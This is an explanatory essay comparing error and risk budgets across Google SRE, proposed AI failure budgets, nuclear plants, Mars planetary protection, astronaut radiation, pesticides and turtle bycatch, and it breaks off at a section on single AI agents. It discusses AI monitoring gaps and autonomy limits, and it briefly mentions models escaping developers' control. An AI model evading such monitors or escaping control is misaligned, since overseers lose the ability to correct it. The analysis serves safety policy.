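Google's *Alerting on SLOs* recommends paging an engineer when a service uses 2% of its 30-day error budget in one hour. Thirty days contain 720 hours, so the burn rate is 0.02 × 720 = 14.4. At that rate, a full budget would last 50 hours, and a service with a 99.9% target would be failing 1.44% of requests. The document also recommends paging an engineer when a service uses 5% in six hours, and creating a ticket for the next working day when it uses 10% in three days.

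These alerts depend on a steady supply of events. A service with 10 requests an hour and a 99.9% target can have only seven failures in 30 days, and a single failure uses 13.9% of the budget. An engineer cannot tell from one failure whether something is wrong. A budget for rare and serious AI harms would have the same problem.

Alerts can also come too late. With a 99.999% target, a complete outage uses up the month's budget in 26 seconds, before many monitoring systems have taken a single measurement. Google suggests releasing a change to 1% of users first, so that if it fails completely for them, the budget lasts 43 minutes. An AI developer could release a new model the same way, but this would help only with harms that appear while the release is still small.

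### Does AI harm meet the same conditions?

Error budgets suit online services because failures are frequent, monitors detect them, engineers can reverse the changes that caused them, and affected customers can leave. AI harms sometimes meet some of these conditions.

Some dangerous situations are common enough that a budget for bad responses to them would not lack cases. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.07% of ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% express suicidal intent. Platformer calculated that, with more than 800 million weekly users, this amounts to 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These are people in distress, not necessarily people whom ChatGPT harmed. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change the reported rates.

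Much rarer failures take many runs to measure, even in a laboratory. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that capable models fail systematically on certain math problems, and needed up to 156 times fewer runs when they concentrated on those problems. Testers can use this shortcut only if they know roughly where the failures are.

A more general weakness is that failures can go undetected. A broken web server usually returns an error that a monitor can count, but when a chatbot gives bad medical advice, standard monitoring records a success because the answer looks normal. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, compared incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services and 13.7% in other services. Part of the gap may be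 due to immaturity, since nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview.

Newer products have had similar trouble. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in March and April 2026 that made its coding assistant worse. The company's internal use and tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and it credits user reports with identifying them. Privacy controls can make such problems harder to investigate. Willison (2025) quotes an earlier Anthropic review in which these controls limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine. In the AI agent system that *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) studies, 67 automatic checks ran on empty text for months without anyone noticing, so an error budget that relied on them would have appeared unused.

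Software teams can often reverse a faulty change. Anthropic undid or fixed its three changes within 4 to 34 days of making them. But this only prevents further harm. Nobody can retrieve a leaked medical record or undo an injury the way a user can retry a failed web request.

Google does not rely on error budgets for irreversible losses. If a bug shows one user's private contacts to another, *Embracing Risk* says it is appropriate to take the whole service down, regardless of how much budget is left. In *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, an article for the computing association USENIX, Falzone and Sloss (2024) write that Google's products now have "losses that must never occur", such as privacy breaches and data loss, and that error budgets cannot effectively address them.

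Falzone and Sloss's main example is a 2021 outage. An automatic system received wrong data about how much computing capacity an important service was using, and scheduled a cut to far below what the service needed. The system delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it never notified anyone. The pending cut caused no errors during that time, so it would have used none of an error budget. They recommend looking for such dangerous states directly. An AI model with an undiscovered flaw could be in a similar state for months.

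AI harm is furthest from meeting the last condition, that the people who bear the failures can leave. *Embracing Risk* considers a service with $1 million in revenue that could raise its availability from 99.9% to 99.99%. The improvement is worth $1 million × 0.0009 = $900, so the company should pay for it only if it costs less. This calculation makes sense when failures lose the company sales and unhappy customers can go elsewhere. But someone defrauded by a criminal using an AI model may never have been the developer's customer, so the loss doesn't appear in the developer's revenue. For the same reason, a company that may reasonably loosen an uptime target for its own customers has a much weaker claim to decide how much harm outsiders should accept.

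### Failure budgets for AI

The most detailed attempt to carry error budgets over to AI is in *Evaluation Blindness*, from August 2026. Its failure budget B is the highest acceptable number of weighted failures per 1,000 requests. B is 1 for critical decisions such as granting credit, 5 for customer service, 20 for internal tools and 100 for experiments. A critical failure counts as 3, a high-severity one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5. The share of the budget in use, called utilization, is

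U = W / (N/1,000) × 100% / B,

where W is the weighted number of failures that the operator has observed and N is the number of requests. A use case is "healthy" below 50%, "elevated" from 50% to 80%, in "warning" from 80% to 100%, and "breached" above that.

The paper illustrates this with an invented financial firm. In one month its credit assistant has one critical and one high-severity failure, and its customer chatbot has two high-severity failures.

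| Use case | Requests | B | Weighted failures | Published result | Result from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit decisions | 100,000 | 1 | 5 | 50%, warning | 5%, healthy |
| Customer chatbot | 500,000 | 5 | 4 | 0.16%, healthy | 0.16%, healthy |
| Internal search | 50,000 | 20 | 0 | 0%, healthy | 0%, healthy |

The published result for credit decisions is wrong. Five weighted failures in 100,000 requests is a rate of 0.05 per 1,000, which is 5% of a budget of 1 per 1,000. Even 50% would count as "elevated", not "warning".

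The mistake hides how many failures the budget allows. *Evaluation Blindness* presents the warning as evidence that severity weights make the budget sensitive to just two serious failures. Under the paper's own formula, however, the credit assistant could have 33 critical failures in a month without a breach, and the chatbot could have 833. The limit for critical decisions is also poorly supported. The paper justifies it as a rate of *undetected* failures consistent with the Basel banking rules, but the formula counts observed failures, and the source cited for Basel is an EU regulation on digital resilience.

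The paper reports two tests of its system for classifying failures. In one, a second expert independently assigned 20 incidents to the same classes as the author had. In the other, a keyword program matched the author's labels on 49 of 50 incidents, though the author had developed the program's rules on those same incidents. The budget is only a proposal. It has no fixed period, and each organization would decide the consequences of a breach.

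The paper's main finding is that no monitoring alert fired in 19 of the 36 public incidents it examined (53%). People discovered these failures through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. Undetected failures add nothing to W, so without independent checks on detection, the budget rewards poor monitoring.

Other proposals give more detail on what should happen as the budget runs down. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) sets a target for the share of correct decisions by a company's AI agents. A 99% target allows 100 errors in 10,000 decisions. Errors include invented actions, policy breaches and cost overruns. The agents may do more on their own while plenty of the budget remains. As it shrinks, people review more of their decisions, and when it reaches zero, the company stops expanding their autonomy. The formula has no severity weights, so a cost overrun counts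 as much as a policy breach.

*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) similarly limits a coding agent's autonomy according to how much of an error budget it is expected to use, its computing costs and its demands on human attention. *From Craft to Kernel* (2026) limits the remaining risk in each session with an agent and uses that limit to decide how strict safety checks should be. Telukunta and colleagues support their framework with studies of past failures, available tools and company practices, but none of those studies tests whether tying autonomy to an error budget reduces harm.

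## Allowances counted in probability: nuclear plants and missions to Mars

Error budgets work when failures are common enough to count. Nuclear meltdowns are too rare for that, and space scientists in the 1960s could not wait to see whether Earth microbes had colonized Mars, so both fields set their allowances as probabilities. US nuclear plants still use such an allowance. The one for Mars lasted about 15 years before the scientists in charge gave up on calculating it.

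### A time limit calculated from risk

The license of a US nuclear plant specifies which safety equipment has to work while the reactor runs. If one of two backup pumps fails, for example, the operator has to repair it within a fixed "completion time", such as seven days, or shut the reactor down. That limit stays the same whatever else is broken, even though a week without the pump is more dangerous if an emergency generator is also out of service.

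In 2007 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted an industry guideline, NEI 06-09, that lets a plant use its current risk to calculate a longer time limit for restoring out-of-service equipment. The plant needs a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of how accidents could happen. Engineers list the events that could start an accident, such as a loss of outside power, and estimate how often each occurs. They then estimate how likely the safety systems are to fail in response, including the chance that a shared cause disables several at once. Adding up the frequencies of all the paths to serious melting of the fuel gives the core-damage frequency, a hazard rate per year.

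The charge for broken equipment is the extra hazard multiplied by time. In the notation of EPRI's *CRM Tutorial* (2026), from the electric power industry's research institute,

added core-damage probability = (current frequency − baseline frequency) × time.

Added frequency is measured from a baseline with all equipment available. Pietrangelo (2006), of the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute, sent the NRC a draft of the guideline, which sets the limit on added probability at 1 in 100,000. If the added frequency is 5 in 10,000 a year, the operator reaches the limit in 0.00001 / 0.0005 = 0.02 years, or 7.3 days. At a tenth of the limit, the operator must start taking precautions, such as postponing other risky work or speeding up the repair.

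| Added core-damage frequency per year | Precautions start after | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.7 days | 30 days (the formula gives 36.5) |
| 5 in 10,000 | 17.5 hours | 7.3 days |
| 8 in 10,000 | 11 hours | 4.6 days |

No calculated time may exceed 30 days, however low the risk. The extension also ends at once if the plant's total core-damage frequency reaches 1 in 1,000 a year, even though the allowance would last more than three days at that rate. A second set of limits, ten times stricter, covers accidents that release a lot of radioactivity early. The operator has to obey whichever limit it reaches first.

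The time limit changes with the state of the plant. Suppose a pump with an ordinary completion time of three days fails, adding 5 in 10,000 a year to the core damage frequency, and four days later a second fault raises the added frequency to 8 in 10,000. By then the plant has used 55% of its allowance. The remaining 45% lasts 2.1 days at the new rate, so the limit falls from 7.3 days to about 6.1 days after the first failure. According to the NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation*, a template for approving these programs, the operator has to recalculate the limit before any planned change and within 12 hours of an unplanned one (sooner if the ordinary completion time is shorter).

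The template also covers faults that could affect several machines. If a pump fails unexpectedly and the operator has not yet established whether its twin has the same defect, the operator must either include the higher chance of joint failure in the calculation or take extra measures to protect the remaining equipment. If both pumps fail and the system can no longer perform its function, the plant must not use a calculated time.

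### What happens at the limit, and afterwards

When the time runs out, the operator must follow the shutdown steps already in the license. In the NRC's example, the reactor must stop producing power within 6 hours and reach a cold shutdown within 36. Repairing the equipment during those hours cancels the shutdown. The exhaustion rule is specific and familiar to the staff, and it existed before anyone calculated a risk budget.

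However, the allowance resets to 1 in 100,000 once the operator has restored all the equipment that exceeded its ordinary completion time. A plant that used ten full allowances in a year would add 1 in 10,000 to its chance of core damage without exceeding any of them.

Pietrangelo's draft also requires each plant to record the risk it adds during extensions and to review the total separately at least every two refueling cycles, usually three to four years. The plant compares the total with the NRC's guidelines for small increases in risk, in Regulatory Guide 1.174, and takes corrective action "as appropriate". This is much weaker than an automatic shutdown, because the review comes after the plant has taken the risk and the draft doesn't specify the corrective action.

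The operator calculates how much risk counts against its allowance, and NRC inspectors check whether the actual risk was higher. The NRC's *Inspection Manual* expresses any underestimate as a probability "deficit". An operator that leaves a broken valve out of its calculation can therefore receive a finding even if nothing happened while the valve was broken.

A low risk estimate is not enough for approval either. Regulatory Guide 1.177, *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NRC, last revised 2021), covers changes to completion times. Under its principles, a change must also comply with existing regulations, preserve several layers of defense and adequate safety margins, and have its effects monitored. These conditions give some protection if the risk model is wrong.

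### A shared allowance for Mars

The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, wanted to keep Earth microbes off Mars until biologists had looked for life there. Microbes that spread could ruin the search permanently. In 1964 COSPAR recommended that each lander have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying even one live microbe, and that each unsterilized flyby or orbiter have at most a 3 in 100,000 chance of hitting the planet by accident.

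These limits were thresholds for each lander, so one hundred landers could each have met theirs and together had a chance of almost 1% of carrying a live microbe to Mars. In 1969 COSPAR adopted a limit on the total, allowing a probability of at most 1 in 1,000 that a planet would be contaminated "during the period of biological exploration" (quoted in Stabekis, *COSPAR Policy Development Process*, 2017). COSPAR assumed that this period would last 20 years, until 1988, and include 100 missions. An equal share for each mission would have been 1 in 100,000.

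COSPAR divided the allowance among countries instead. According to NASA's *When Biospheres Collide* (2015), a history of planetary protection, the United States and the Soviet Union each received 4.4 in 10,000, and all other countries shared 1.2 in 10,000. NASA's planetary quarantine officer then divided the American share among missions, and a contractor kept a record of the estimated contamination risk from past flights and the allocations for future ones.

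The officer could reallocate the allowance among missions. The two Viking missions, which landed on Mars in 1976, each started with an allocation of 7.2 in 100,000. After earlier Mariner missions succeeded, NASA raised the Viking missions' combined allocation to 2 in 10,000, or 45% of the American share. Hall writes in *Planetary Quarantine* that the method generally favored orbiters and flybys over landers. A spacecraft meant to miss the planet can often meet its limit with reliable guidance, whereas a lander needs expensive decontamination.

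The shares protected Mars only if every country stayed within its own. *Planetary Contamination II*, a paper on Soviet and American practice, compares the problem to fallout from nuclear tests and argues that sensible national limits depend on how many microbes other countries have already delivered. Otherwise a careful country could spend a great deal and barely reduce the total risk. COSPAR relied on members to report their own sterilization procedures and calculations, which it asked for within six months after launch, when it was too late to change the spacecraft.

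### The factor nobody could measure

Mission planners calculated the charge for one mission by multiplying a series of estimates. The version in the National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection* is

P_c = N₀ × R × P_S × P_I × P_R × P_g.

Here N₀ is the number of microbes on the spacecraft before sterilization, and R is the fraction that remains afterwards. P_S is the chance that a microbe survives the journey, P_I the chance that the spacecraft reaches the surface, and P_R the chance that the microbe gets out of the spacecraft. P_g is the chance that it then grows on Mars. The formula is an approximation that holds only when the result is far below 1.

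Some of these factors were uncertain but could be tested by experiment. NASA fired rocket engines containing known numbers of bacteria and counted the survivors. Even the initial number of microbes on a spacecraft was hard to establish, because many were inside sealed parts. Estimates for a Viking-type lander ranged from 100,000 to 1 billion, a difference that changed the necessary sterilization time by more than 20 hours.

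Estimates of the chance that microbes would grow on Mars varied widely. In the early 1960s, after tests in simulated Martian conditions, L. D. Jaffe of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) put it at about 1, or near certainty. Schalkowsky et al. treated 1 in 1,000 as a conservative value. The Space Science Board, which advised NASA, recommended 1 in 10,000 in 1970, and a 1978 National Research Council report gave far lower figures for different parts of the planet. Under Viking's allocation of 1 in 10,000 per lander, these estimates lead to very different limits on how many live microbes a lander could release.

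| Estimate | Chance that one microbe grows | Live microbes allowed per lander |
|---|---|---|
| Jaffe, early 1960s | About 1 | 0.0001 |
| Schalkowsky et al. | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Space Science Board, 1970 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| National Research Council, 1978, polar caps | 1 in 10 million | 1,000 |
| National Research Council, 1978, surface away from the poles | Below 1 in 10 billion | More than 1 million |

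(A limit of 0.0001 microbes means one live microbe in 10,000 landings.)

Part of this spread arose because Viking's measurements showed how hostile Mars is to life. But the National Academies also describe the 1978 values as subjective and disputed. The allowance stayed at 1 in 1,000 while the estimated risk from the same spacecraft fell by a factor of up to 10 billion. By the lowest figure, an unsterilized lander carrying 300,000 spores would have had a contamination risk of less than 3 in 100,000, well within Viking's allocation.

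In *The Voyager Planetary Quarantine Model*, Chamberlain (1967) listed every route he could identify by which a planned Mars mission might contaminate the planet, from leaking fuel to fragments of a spacecraft hit by a meteorite. He conceded that such a model could not prove that a mission met its limit, because the chance that the engineers had overlooked an important route might well be larger than the tiny allowance set aside for unknown ones. He still thought the exercise worthwhile as a rational attempt to meet the requirement.

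### From probabilities to categories

In 1982 NASA proposed a simpler system that relied less on mathematical models, and COSPAR adopted it in 1984. Missions now fall into five categories by destination and type. Some need no precautions, some need only documentation, and Mars landers must meet limits on how many bacterial spores they carry. COSPAR (2024) still uses categories. The National Research Council supported the change in a 1992 review, saying it was "difficult, if not impossible" to estimate the potential for contaminating Mars. The Council considered the chance of microbes growing there negligible and worried more that microbes from one mission would spoil a later mission's life-detection experiments.

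Under rules that followed this review, a lander that does not look for life may carry up to 300,000 spores on its surface. One that does look for life must meet the standard of the sterilized Viking landers, equivalent to 30 spores. Engineers can check the higher limit with swabs and the lower one by applying a certified heat treatment. The count is imperfect because laboratory cultures can miss up to 99% of the microbes in a population, but two laboratories are much more likely to agree on it than on the chance of growth.

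With the simpler rules, COSPAR returned to thresholds, which it had used before adopting a budget. These rules have two drawbacks. A spore limit still implies an assumption about how likely the spores are to grow, but the rules no longer include that assumption. The limits also apply to each mission separately, so ten landers may carry ten times as many spores as one.

Some probability requirements remain. Mars orbiters that do not meet the spore limit must have a 99% chance of staying in orbit for 20 years and a 95% chance of staying there for 50. But the National Academies note that these periods restart with each launch, whereas the old allowance had a fixed end date.

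### Which one frontier AI resembles

The nuclear calculation has much better inputs. Pumps, valves and generators fail often enough for plants to keep records, whereas no such records existed for microbes on Mars. The NRC's template relies on each plant's own operating experience. If a pump fails three times as often as the model assumes, the discrepancy will eventually show up in the records. The total is still an extrapolation, because core damage is so rare.

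A few parts of a frontier AI system have failure rates that can be measured, as a nuclear plant's pumps do. A developer can measure how often a filter misses a forbidden request or how many hours a monitoring system is down. The later steps toward a catastrophe are more like the growth of Earth microbes on Mars, because there is no record of past failures from which to estimate their probability. Nobody has such a record for people building working biological weapons with a model's help, or for models causing disasters after escaping their developers' control.

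Because the factors multiply, good data on one cannot make up for ignorance about another. Suppose a developer knows to within 10% that its filter misses 1 in 10,000 dangerous requests, while experts put the chance that a missed request leads to disaster anywhere between 1 in a million and 1 in a billion. The risk from each dangerous request is then uncertain by a factor of about 1,000, so a budget of 1% might last a year or a thousand years.

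Anterola and colleagues' misuse formula multiplies uncertain factors in the same way. Banerjee and Raju divide risk among a system's parts, much as Chamberlain's model divided a mission's allowance among different routes of contamination. These methods make assumptions visible and show which ones matter most, but they cannot supply the missing failure records.

An AI risk model would also go out of date faster. The NRC requires a plant's risk model to match the plant as built, operated and maintained. Reactors change slowly, but AI developers release new models every few months and users keep finding new uses for them, so evidence about one system may be of little use in assessing the next.

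AI developers could still adopt fixed completion times, which nuclear plants had before they could calculate them from risk. If a misuse monitor stopped working, the developer would have a set number of hours to restore it or suspend the services that depend on it. Choosing the number would take judgment, but not an estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

COSPAR could have kept a total when it began counting spores instead of probabilities, by limiting the spores on all landers together. An AI regulator could similarly count something measurable, such as dangerous requests that get past a filter, and limit the sum across all of a developer's models. The sum would rise with every release, though it would not measure how likely any one request was to end in disaster.

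## Allowances counted in exposure or actual harm: astronauts, pesticides and fisheries

A budget is easier to run when somebody can measure how much of it each use takes. NASA measures the radiation its astronauts absorb. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adds up people's exposure to each pesticide, and observers on Hawaii's swordfish boats count the sea turtles that crews catch by accident.

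### An astronaut's career dose

NASA limits an astronaut's career radiation dose from spaceflight to less than 600 millisieverts (mSv). A millisievert is a unit of radiation dose, weighted for the damage that different kinds of radiation do to the body. A chest CT scan delivers about 7 mSv, according to *Considering clonal hematopoiesis of indeterminate potential in space radiation risk analysis*.

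NASA's radiation limit for astronauts started as a judgment about acceptable cancer risk. The National Academies' *Space Radiation and Astronaut Health* (2021) traces it to 1970, when all of NASA's astronauts were men. An advisory committee proposed a limit of 4,000 mSv, the dose it estimated would roughly double a man's natural chance of cancer between the ages of 35 and 55. In 1989 a second group of advisers proposed capping the lifetime risk of death from radiation-induced cancer at 3%. They chose 3% because workers in "less safe" industries, such as farming and construction, then had a 2% to 5% lifetime risk of a fatal accident. NASA has used the 3% figure since 1995.

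In NASA's risk model, the same radiation dose is more dangerous for women and younger people, so a 3% limit on risk meant different dose limits, from about 180 mSv for a 30-year-old woman to about 700 mSv for a 60-year-old man. The astronaut Peggy Whitson said in 2013 that a woman could fly only 45% to 50% as many missions as a man, according to Axios' *Equality in space through new radiation limits* (2021).

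NASA now applies one limit to everyone, calculated for a 35-year-old woman because the model puts her at the highest risk. This change alone would have left her limit where it was and lowered the limit for a 55-year-old man. But NASA also changed how it handles uncertainty. Under the old rule, the risk had to stay below 3% even near the top of the model's range of estimates (the 97.5th percentile). Under the new one, only the average estimate has to. As a result, the allowed dose rose about threefold for a 35-year-old woman and by half for a 55-year-old man. (The National Academies also give her old limit as 120 mSv, which would make the increase fivefold.)

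Fairness explains why there is a single number, but not why NASA chose 600. The National Academies accepted the change but noted that it seems to conflict with NASA's duty to keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable. They also urged NASA to re-examine the 3%, which was originally based on a comparison with hazardous jobs, because the risk of a fatal injury in those jobs is now less than a tenth of that. NASA has kept the 3%, and its current standard compares it with the risks of smoking and lack of exercise instead.

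### When a person's allowance runs out

Before each mission, NASA adds the projected radiation dose to the dose from all the astronaut's earlier flights. An astronaut whose total would exceed the limit needs a waiver to fly. The allowance never renews, unlike a nuclear plant's or a Google team's.

*First evaluation of wearable radiation protection for human deep space exploration* estimates that an astronaut in deep space receives about 2 mSv a day when the Sun is least active and 0.6 mSv when it is most active. The 600 mSv allowance would last about 300 days at the first rate and 975 days at the second. One solar storm like that of October 1989 would use up 36.5% of it for someone in NASA's Orion capsule without a protective vest. NASA therefore also requires spacecraft designers to keep the dose from such a storm below 250 mSv. NASA's *Design for Ionizing Radiation Protection* (2023) requires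 monitors to alert the crew in time to take shelter when radiation rises past a set level.

Radiation dose can be measured, but the resulting harm is still an estimate. The National Academies cite a calculation that a 40-year-old woman on a 1,000-day Mars expedition would have a 5.1% risk of fatal cancer, with a range from 1.6% to 16.4%. NASA does not revise the dose limit every time the risk model changes, but waits for new data that would shift the dose corresponding to a 3% risk by at least 30%. The scientists protecting Mars from microbes had no similarly stable unit of measurement.

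Whitson reached her limit under the old rules. She retired from NASA in 2018 after 665 days in space and told Brueck, in *The incredible career of NASA's Peggy Whitson*, "I have hit my radiation limit." In an interview with Business Record, *Whitson too radioactive to go to Mars?*, she pointed out that she could still fly on a commercial mission independent of NASA. She later did, and a 20-day private flight in 2025 brought her total to 695 days (NASA, 2025). NASA had replaced that limit by then, so the flight did not necessarily break any rule. But her body accumulates the dose whoever pays for the flight, so a lifetime allowance protects her fully only if every employer keeps to it.

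NASA has dealt with a similar problem within a single mission. A crew may travel in several vehicles, and the designers of each might expect the others to make up for its weak shielding. NASA's *1.0 Scope*, the opening part of its crew health standard, rules this out by applying cumulative limits to the whole mission, from launch to landing.

A 1,000-day trip to Mars would expose each astronaut to about 1,070 mSv, which exceeds both NASA's limit and the 1,000 mSv that the Canadian, European and Russian agencies allow. The National Academies expect NASA to need waivers for the mission and for each astronaut. When they reported in 2021, nobody had laid out exactly how to get one, according to Scientific American's *New Space Radiation Limits Needed for NASA Astronauts, Report Says*.

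### The pesticide risk cup

A person may be exposed to the same pesticide on apples, in tap water and on a treated lawn. Regulators could judge these exposures separately until the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 required EPA to combine them. EPA sets a "tolerance" for each food, the most pesticide residue that the food may legally contain. By law, it may set one only if there is "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result from aggregate exposure" (quoted in EPA, 2026).

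Regulators call the total allowance a "risk cup". To set its size, toxicologists usually take the highest dose that had no effect on laboratory animals and divide it by 100 or more. Suppose residues in food fill 50% of a pesticide's cup, drinking water 30% and home use 15%. Using the pesticide on a new crop would add 10% and exceed the allowance, although 10% would be harmless by itself. The manufacturer has to give up another use first or reduce exposure in some other way.

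The cup limits how much of a pesticide people take in over a day or another fixed period, and intake from earlier periods does not count against it. It is therefore a ceiling that all uses share. AI developers whose products affect the same people could likewise share a ceiling.

EPA's count is much less direct than NASA's, because nobody measures what a particular child has eaten. EPA instead reviews crop field trials, food-processing studies and tests of food on sale, and it repeats these reviews only periodically.

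The insecticide chlorpyrifos shows what can happen when total exposure exceeds the allowance. Two environmental groups petitioned EPA in 2007 to revoke all tolerances for it, and in April 2021 a federal appeals court ordered the agency to issue a final rule by August 20. EPA's *Chlorpyrifos; Tolerance Revocations* (2021) revoked every tolerance, effective February 2022, because the agency could not conclude that aggregate exposure was safe. Defending the decision, EPA (2022) explained that its analysis had found that combined exposure from food, drinking water and home use exceeded safe levels. The law requires evidence of safety, so EPA did not have to prove that the residues had made anyone ill.

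A second appeals court overturned the revocation in 2023, which brought the old tolerances back into force. The court held that EPA should have considered keeping some uses, since the agency had identified 11 candidates in 2020. These include apples, soybeans, strawberries and wheat (DTN Progressive Farmer, *EPA Further Restricts Chlorpyrifos Use*, 2024). In December 2024, 17 years after the petition, EPA (2024) proposed to revoke all the tolerances except those for the 11 crops.

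These crops had accounted for about 55% of the chlorpyrifos used on farms from 2014 to 2018, according to Agriculture Dive. EPA planned to add limits on where and how heavily farmers could spray. Exposure had to fall because it exceeded the allowance, but the allowance didn't determine which farmers would have to stop using chlorpyrifos, and the courts and EPA spent years on that question.

Under the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, the law also lets EPA keep certain existing tolerances that exceed the normal risk limit if the pesticide prevents a greater health risk or a significant disruption of the domestic food supply. For effects such as cancer, where regulators may assume that no dose is entirely safe, the yearly risk may then reach ten times the normal limit, a fixed cap that NASA's waivers lack.

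### Seventeen turtles

Crews in Hawaii's shallow-set longline fishery catch swordfish with long lines of baited hooks hung 30 to 90 meters deep. The hooks also catch loggerhead and leatherback turtles. From 2004 the fishery had a yearly cap on "interactions", meaning turtles that its gear hooked or entangled. The Western Pacific Regional Fishery Management Council (2019), which helps write the fishing rules, describes how the cap later changed.

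| From | Loggerheads per year | Leatherbacks per year | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 17 | 16 | First caps |
| 2010 | 46 | 16 | New fishery plan |
| 2011 | 17 | 16 | Court order |
| 2012 | 34 | 26 | New assessment of the risk to turtles |
| 2019 | 17 | 26 | Court settlement |
| 2020 | No fleet cap | 16 | New rules |

The count was unusually good because a federal observer sailed on every boat. In the Hawaiian tuna fleet, which sets its hooks deeper, observers covered only about 20% of the fishing. *The developmental biogeography of hawksbill sea turtles in the North Pacific*, which uses data up to 2014, therefore relied on estimates of that fleet's turtle catch. An observer can also see which boat hooked a turtle, whereas it is often unclear whether an AI model caused an injury.

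The fishery closed in 2018 because of a lawsuit, not because it had reached its cap. Environmental groups had sued over the higher limits of 2012, and in December 2017 an appeals court rejected the National Marine Fisheries Service's finding that the fishery did not jeopardize loggerheads. The two sides settled, and the fishery closed on May 8, 2018 for the rest of the year. By then, crews had caught 33 of the 34 loggerheads allowed, according to the council's press release, *Closure of Swordfish fishery underscores Sea Turtle management success* (2018).

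From January 2019, the settlement cut the loggerhead cap to 17, and the fleet reached it in less than three months. Saving Seafood (2019), an industry news site, reported on March 22 that a vessel had caught the seventeenth turtle. The National Marine Fisheries Service's *Pacific Island Fisheries; Closure of the 2019 Hawaii Shallow-Set Pelagic Longline Fishery* (2019) closed the fishery from March 27 to the end of the year. Crews had to take their lines out of the water as soon as they received notice. Most of this fishing takes place between January and March, so they lost a smaller share of their annual swordfish catch than the nine-month closure suggests.

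A shared cap gives each crew only a weak reason to be careful. Between 11 and 28 boats fish each year, and even a crew that has caught no turtles has to stop once the others have caught 17. *Observer coverage and interaction rates* reports no evidence that crews changed their behavior near the limit in a way that would have affected its analysis of catches from 2005 to 2021. This is consistent with a weak incentive, although the study compared ways to estimate catches and was not designed to test how the cap affects crews.

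In 2019 the Western Pacific Regional Fishery Management Council complained instead that the caps kept the catch within the limit but did not prompt an early response when crews began catching turtles unusually fast, and that they could close the fishery early in the year. The loggerhead population was also growing, by 2.4% a year according to Saving Seafood. In 2020 the National Marine Fisheries Service removed the fleet's loggerhead cap, lowered the fleet's leatherback cap from 26 to 16, and limited each fishing trip to five loggerheads and two leatherbacks.

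For loggerheads, a limit per trip makes each crew responsible for its own catch, but it does not cap the fleet's total, and twenty trips could catch 100 loggerheads between them. The government still limits the total by authorizing a certain catch under the Endangered Species Act. If the fleet exceeds that catch, officials have to reopen their assessment of the fishery (Western Pacific Regional Fishery Management Council, 2020). Exhausting the loggerhead allowance used to halt fishing automatically, and it now leads to a review.

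### Did the harm move elsewhere?

Closing a fishery protects fewer turtles than it seems to if the fishing moves to other waters or fleets. Hawaii lands half of the swordfish that US boats catch, and most of it goes to the mainland. When the fishery closed, buyers could turn to imports, much as users of a suspended AI model might turn to a rival developer. The effect on turtles would then depend on how many the foreign crews caught per ton of swordfish, which Hawaii's observers could not count. A Hawaiian crew that switched to tuna would also have moved from a fleet with a full count of the turtles it caught to one with only an estimate.

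Studies of partial closures show that displacement happens and that its effects vary. But crews shut out of one area can fish in another, so these studies don't measure what happened to turtles when the whole swordfish fishery closed in 2018 and 2019.

*Ecological responses to blue water MPAs* examined marine protected areas that pushed Hawaiian longline boats into other waters. This had conflicting effects on protected species, because accidental catch in the closed areas had been high for some species and low for others. Managers had not assessed whether this tradeoff was acceptable.

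Boats also moved when Hawaii's tuna fleet used up its catch limits. Between 2005 and 2018, these limits closed the eastern Pacific five times and the western and central Pacific five times. *Fishing trip cost modeling using generalized linear model and machine learning methods* describes how crews often kept fishing for tuna in another area. In the western and central Pacific, boats that also held an American Samoa permit could keep fishing because the limit did not cover them.

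The best figures come from a different fishery, which uses gill nets in Pamlico Sound, North Carolina. *Fisheries management in the face of uncertainty* modeled what would have happened if managers had closed part of the sound every September. Observers had recorded 41 turtles caught in September over ten years. The closure would have reduced this to 23 if the displaced crews had stopped fishing, and to 26 if they had moved elsewhere. Displacement would have undone only a sixth of the benefit, mainly because most of the turtles were inside the closed area. Closing waters with no more turtles than their surroundings would be much less effective.

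### Who counts and who can object

| | Astronaut dose | Pesticide risk cup | Turtle cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts | NASA | EPA, partly from field trials | Federal observers on every boat |
| Who bears the harm | The astronaut | People who eat, drink or live near the pesticide | Turtles |
| How fast the count is known | During the flight | At reviews, often years apart | As crews haul in the lines |
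| Did the limit hold? | It ended Whitson's NASA flights; NASA later raised it for most astronauts | Not for chlorpyrifos, whose uses resumed after a court ruling | It closed the fishery in 2019; the loggerhead cap went in 2020 |

Fast counting made the limits enforceable within a year but did not protect them from revision. The turtle cap had the best count of the three and an automatic closure, yet its loggerhead limit lasted only one more season after it took full effect. Regulators had a reasonable case for the change, since the population was growing and, by the council's account, crews released 99% of the turtles alive. (Some of these may have died later.) But the council argued for the change while the closure was keeping boats in port, which is a poor time to decide whether a limit is too strict.

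Astronauts can argue about their own limit, and many want to fly despite the risk. People who eat pesticide residues rarely know how much they have taken in, and turtles cannot argue for themselves. Outside groups acted for both, through the 2007 petition on chlorpyrifos and the lawsuit that halved the loggerhead cap. They could do this because US law set a standard that a court could enforce against the agency in charge of the limit.

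## Risk budgets for the actions of a single AI agent

An operator can also set a budget for a single AI agent, a system that carries out a task by taking actions such as running code, paying refunds or sending emails. Every action passes through software, so the operator can deduct its risk from the budget before it takes place and block any action that would exceed the budget. On Hawaii's fishing boats, by contrast, observers could count turtles only after they were hooked.

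### A limit on the average

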